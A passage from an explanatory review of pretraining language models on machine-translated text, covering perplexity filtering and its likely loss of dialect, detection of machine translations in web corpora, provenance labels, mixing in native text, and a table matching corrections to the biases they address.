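| Translated, unfiltered | 74.3 | 31.1 | 77.7 | 14.4 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.6 | 31.1 | 79.6 | 15.3 |
| Unfiltered, then native | 75.7 | – | 78.5 | – |
| Filtered, then native | 77.5 | – | 80.2 | – |

Filtering closed about 70% of the gap in Hindi understanding but did not improve Hindi generation. The Hindi models trained on about the same number of tokens, so extra text doesn't explain the gain. In the final version of the study, models trained on filtered translations scored 0.87% lower than native-data models on understanding and 2.35% lower on generation. Translated text was also competitive with native text for further pretraining two larger models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

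The filter left some faults of translated text in place. In a separate experiment with English text translated from Hindi, models had to judge whether English sentences were grammatically acceptable. The model trained on native text scored 40.3, compared with 31.1 for the one trained on unfiltered translations and 34.0 for the one trained on filtered translations. Adding native text raised the filtered model's score only to 35.8.

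### Do filters remove dialect and rare forms?

They probably do, although Doshi and colleagues didn't test for it. They checked document length and found no preference for shorter documents. The formula for perplexity shows where the risk lies. For a document of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to token *i*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N])

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Replacing one token with a rare word of probability 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 16 in a ten-token sentence, but only to about 10.1 in a 500-token document. A filter that rejects whole documents for high perplexity should therefore keep one with an occasional rare word. A document written in dialect has unexpected forms throughout, so the filter is much more likely to reject it.

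Losing dialect to a perplexity filter matters more if a developer uses the same filter on native text, because translated corpora contain little dialect to begin with. For translations, the bigger problem may be that the filter undoes the effect of sampling. In Edunov and colleagues' back-translation experiment, sampled English was better training data than beam-search English but had far higher perplexity, so a strict filter would mostly keep translations that resemble beam-search output.

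Simple rules can also remove valid alternative translations. *Get away with less* deleted every English–Hindi pair in which a sentence had more than one translation. Together with other rules, this raised the chrF++ score from 52.4 to 53.1, because many of the alternatives were wrong. But in a Spanish dataset, the same rule would delete both *El doctor* and *La doctora* as translations of "The doctor".

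### Finding machine translations on the web

Developers who collect text from the web first have to find the machine translations in it. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a Yiddish language-model project, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used web corpus. Only 42.2% of the documents were genuine Yiddish from checked sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew. A perplexity filter trained on this corpus would partly select for machine-translated Yiddish.

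Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested how well software can distinguish machine translations from human ones without seeing the source text. They first prompted three models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Without examples, the models caught 14% to 30% of the machine translations into English and 56% to 60% of those into Spanish. On English legal texts, all three flagged a larger share of the human translations as machine-translated than of the actual machine translations. Adding six labelled examples to the prompt didn't reliably help.

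The researchers also trained two smaller models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on 110,000 sentences from EU legal documents, half translated by humans and half by four open translation models. The table shows the percentage of machine translations into English that each classifier detected. The "new systems" are the three commercial models, and a "passage" is a series of consecutive sentences totaling up to 300 tokens.

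| Text | Classifier | Familiar systems, sentences | Familiar systems, passages | New systems, sentences | New systems, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | mDeBERTa | 76 | 94 | 67 | 85 |
| EU law | XLM-R | 88 | 62 | 77 | 54 |
| Medicine | mDeBERTa | 73 | 84 | 63 | 75 |
| Medicine | XLM-R | 73 | 99 | 64 | 93 |
| Conversation | mDeBERTa | 81 | 74 | 70 | 65 |
| Conversation | XLM-R | 77 | 99 | 66 | 92 |

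Both classifiers caught fewer translations from new systems in every case. The commercial models probably also translate better than the open ones, which may explain some of the drop.

False alarms matter as much as missed machine translations. On single medical sentences, mDeBERTa's average accuracy over the human and machine classes was 52%, which implies it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the human translations. Using passages instead of single sentences raised this average in five of the six rows, including mDeBERTa's row for conversation, even though it caught fewer machine translations there.

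XLM-R achieved one of the best results on medical passages. It caught 93% of translations from new systems but, judging by its average accuracy, also flagged about 24% of human ones. If 300 of 1,000 web pages are machine translations and the classifier does equally well on them, it removes 279 translations and 168 human-written pages. The machine-translated share of what remains falls from 30% to about 4%. If only 50 of the pages are machine translations, it removes about five human-written pages for each translation. Cleaning is therefore most worthwhile in languages where translations are common, but losing native text also does the most harm in those languages.

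The classifiers might do better on native pages, because here they had to separate two kinds of translation. In Kong and Macken's study, a classifier distinguished original Chinese from machine translations almost perfectly. But Yemanberhan and colleagues tested Swahili and Afrikaans only with familiar translation systems, so the results for those languages may be too optimistic.

Some detectors had more trouble finding better translations. Across all the languages, the prompted models, when given examples, caught about 46% of the worst translations and 16% of the best. With passages, mDeBERTa's rate fell from 88% for the worst to 55% for the best, while XLM-R's stayed at about 80%. A detector that misses better translations would remove nonsense first and leave fluent pages, which can still have an English frame of reference or a masculine default. For a language with few websites, a checked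 list of sources like the one for Yiddish may be a safer basis for cleaning than a classifier alone.

### Labelling and mixing

Developers who make their own translations can label them, so they don't have to detect them later. Idahl and colleagues keep a link from every translation to its English source document, so anyone who finds a faulty source document can trace and replace all its translations. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) preserves sentence, paragraph and document identifiers in translated European Parliament text. These identifiers also made it possible to match the translations with one another through English, which added 147 language pairs.

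Labels that mark text as machine-translated can carry over to the models trained on it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) names both the model's ordinary German sources and its machine-translated ones. *KletterMix* (2026), a project that translates English pretraining text into German, points out that the processing steps and the variety of the language matter too. Labels let developers limit the translated share or tag translated text in training, as with back-translation, but they don't improve the text itself. They also don't cover translations that were already on the web pages in a supposedly native corpus.

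Mixing in a little native text can help, but the best proportion is still uncertain. In Doshi and colleagues' Hindi experiment, filtered translations with a little native text added did almost as well on understanding tasks as native text alone. Wang and colleagues saw large improvements in French and Indonesian when web text made up less than 3% of the total. Neither team compared a range of proportions. Both also added the native text late in training, so when it is added may matter as well as how much.

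Training a model on translated text in one language need not harm its performance in another. Doshi and colleagues' model trained on native English and native Hindi averaged 75.9 on English tests. Models trained on translated Hindi instead averaged 76.3 when the Hindi was translated from the same English pages used in training, and 76.4 when it was translated from different ones. A developer can apparently translate a different sample for each language without losing performance, which avoids giving every language the same gaps.

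When people can label only a few native examples, Velasco and Roque recommend labelling them for culturally sensitive tasks such as toxicity detection, where translated labels are most likely to be wrong, and translating labelled data for sentiment and inference.

### Matching the correction to the bias

The table shows which problems each correction can address. Some entries are inferences from how the method works, because few of these studies measured bias in downstream models.

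| Correction | Can reduce | Can't fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing source pages by subject | Domain skew | Local knowledge missing from the source language | Less text to choose from |
| Selecting complex sentences | Shortage of complex structures | Domain skew | Possibly a more formal register |
| Translating whole passages | Gender and pronoun errors that context can settle | Gender that the whole text leaves open | Omissions and invented content |
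| Sampling | Exaggeration from beam search | Preferences in the model's own probabilities | More translation errors |
| Producing both gender forms | Masculine defaults in ambiguous text | Errors where gender is clear | Someone must set the proportions |
| Gender-filtered self-training | Errors where gender is clear | Defaults in ambiguous text | Most selected sentences are lost |
| Selective translation | Damage to code and formulas | Social and cultural bias | An extra step that can make mistakes |
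| Quality-estimation filters | Mistranslations | Missing subjects | Possible loss of feminine and neutral forms |
| Perplexity filters | Garbled or unnatural text | Fluent mistranslations | Possible loss of dialect and varied wording |
| Detecting translations | Unlabelled translations in web text | Bias in native pages | Loss of native text |
| Provenance labels | Accidental use of translations as native text | Faults in the translations | Record-keeping |
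| Adding native text | Missing idioms, local knowledge and word forms | Bias in the native text itself | Scarce in the languages that need it most |
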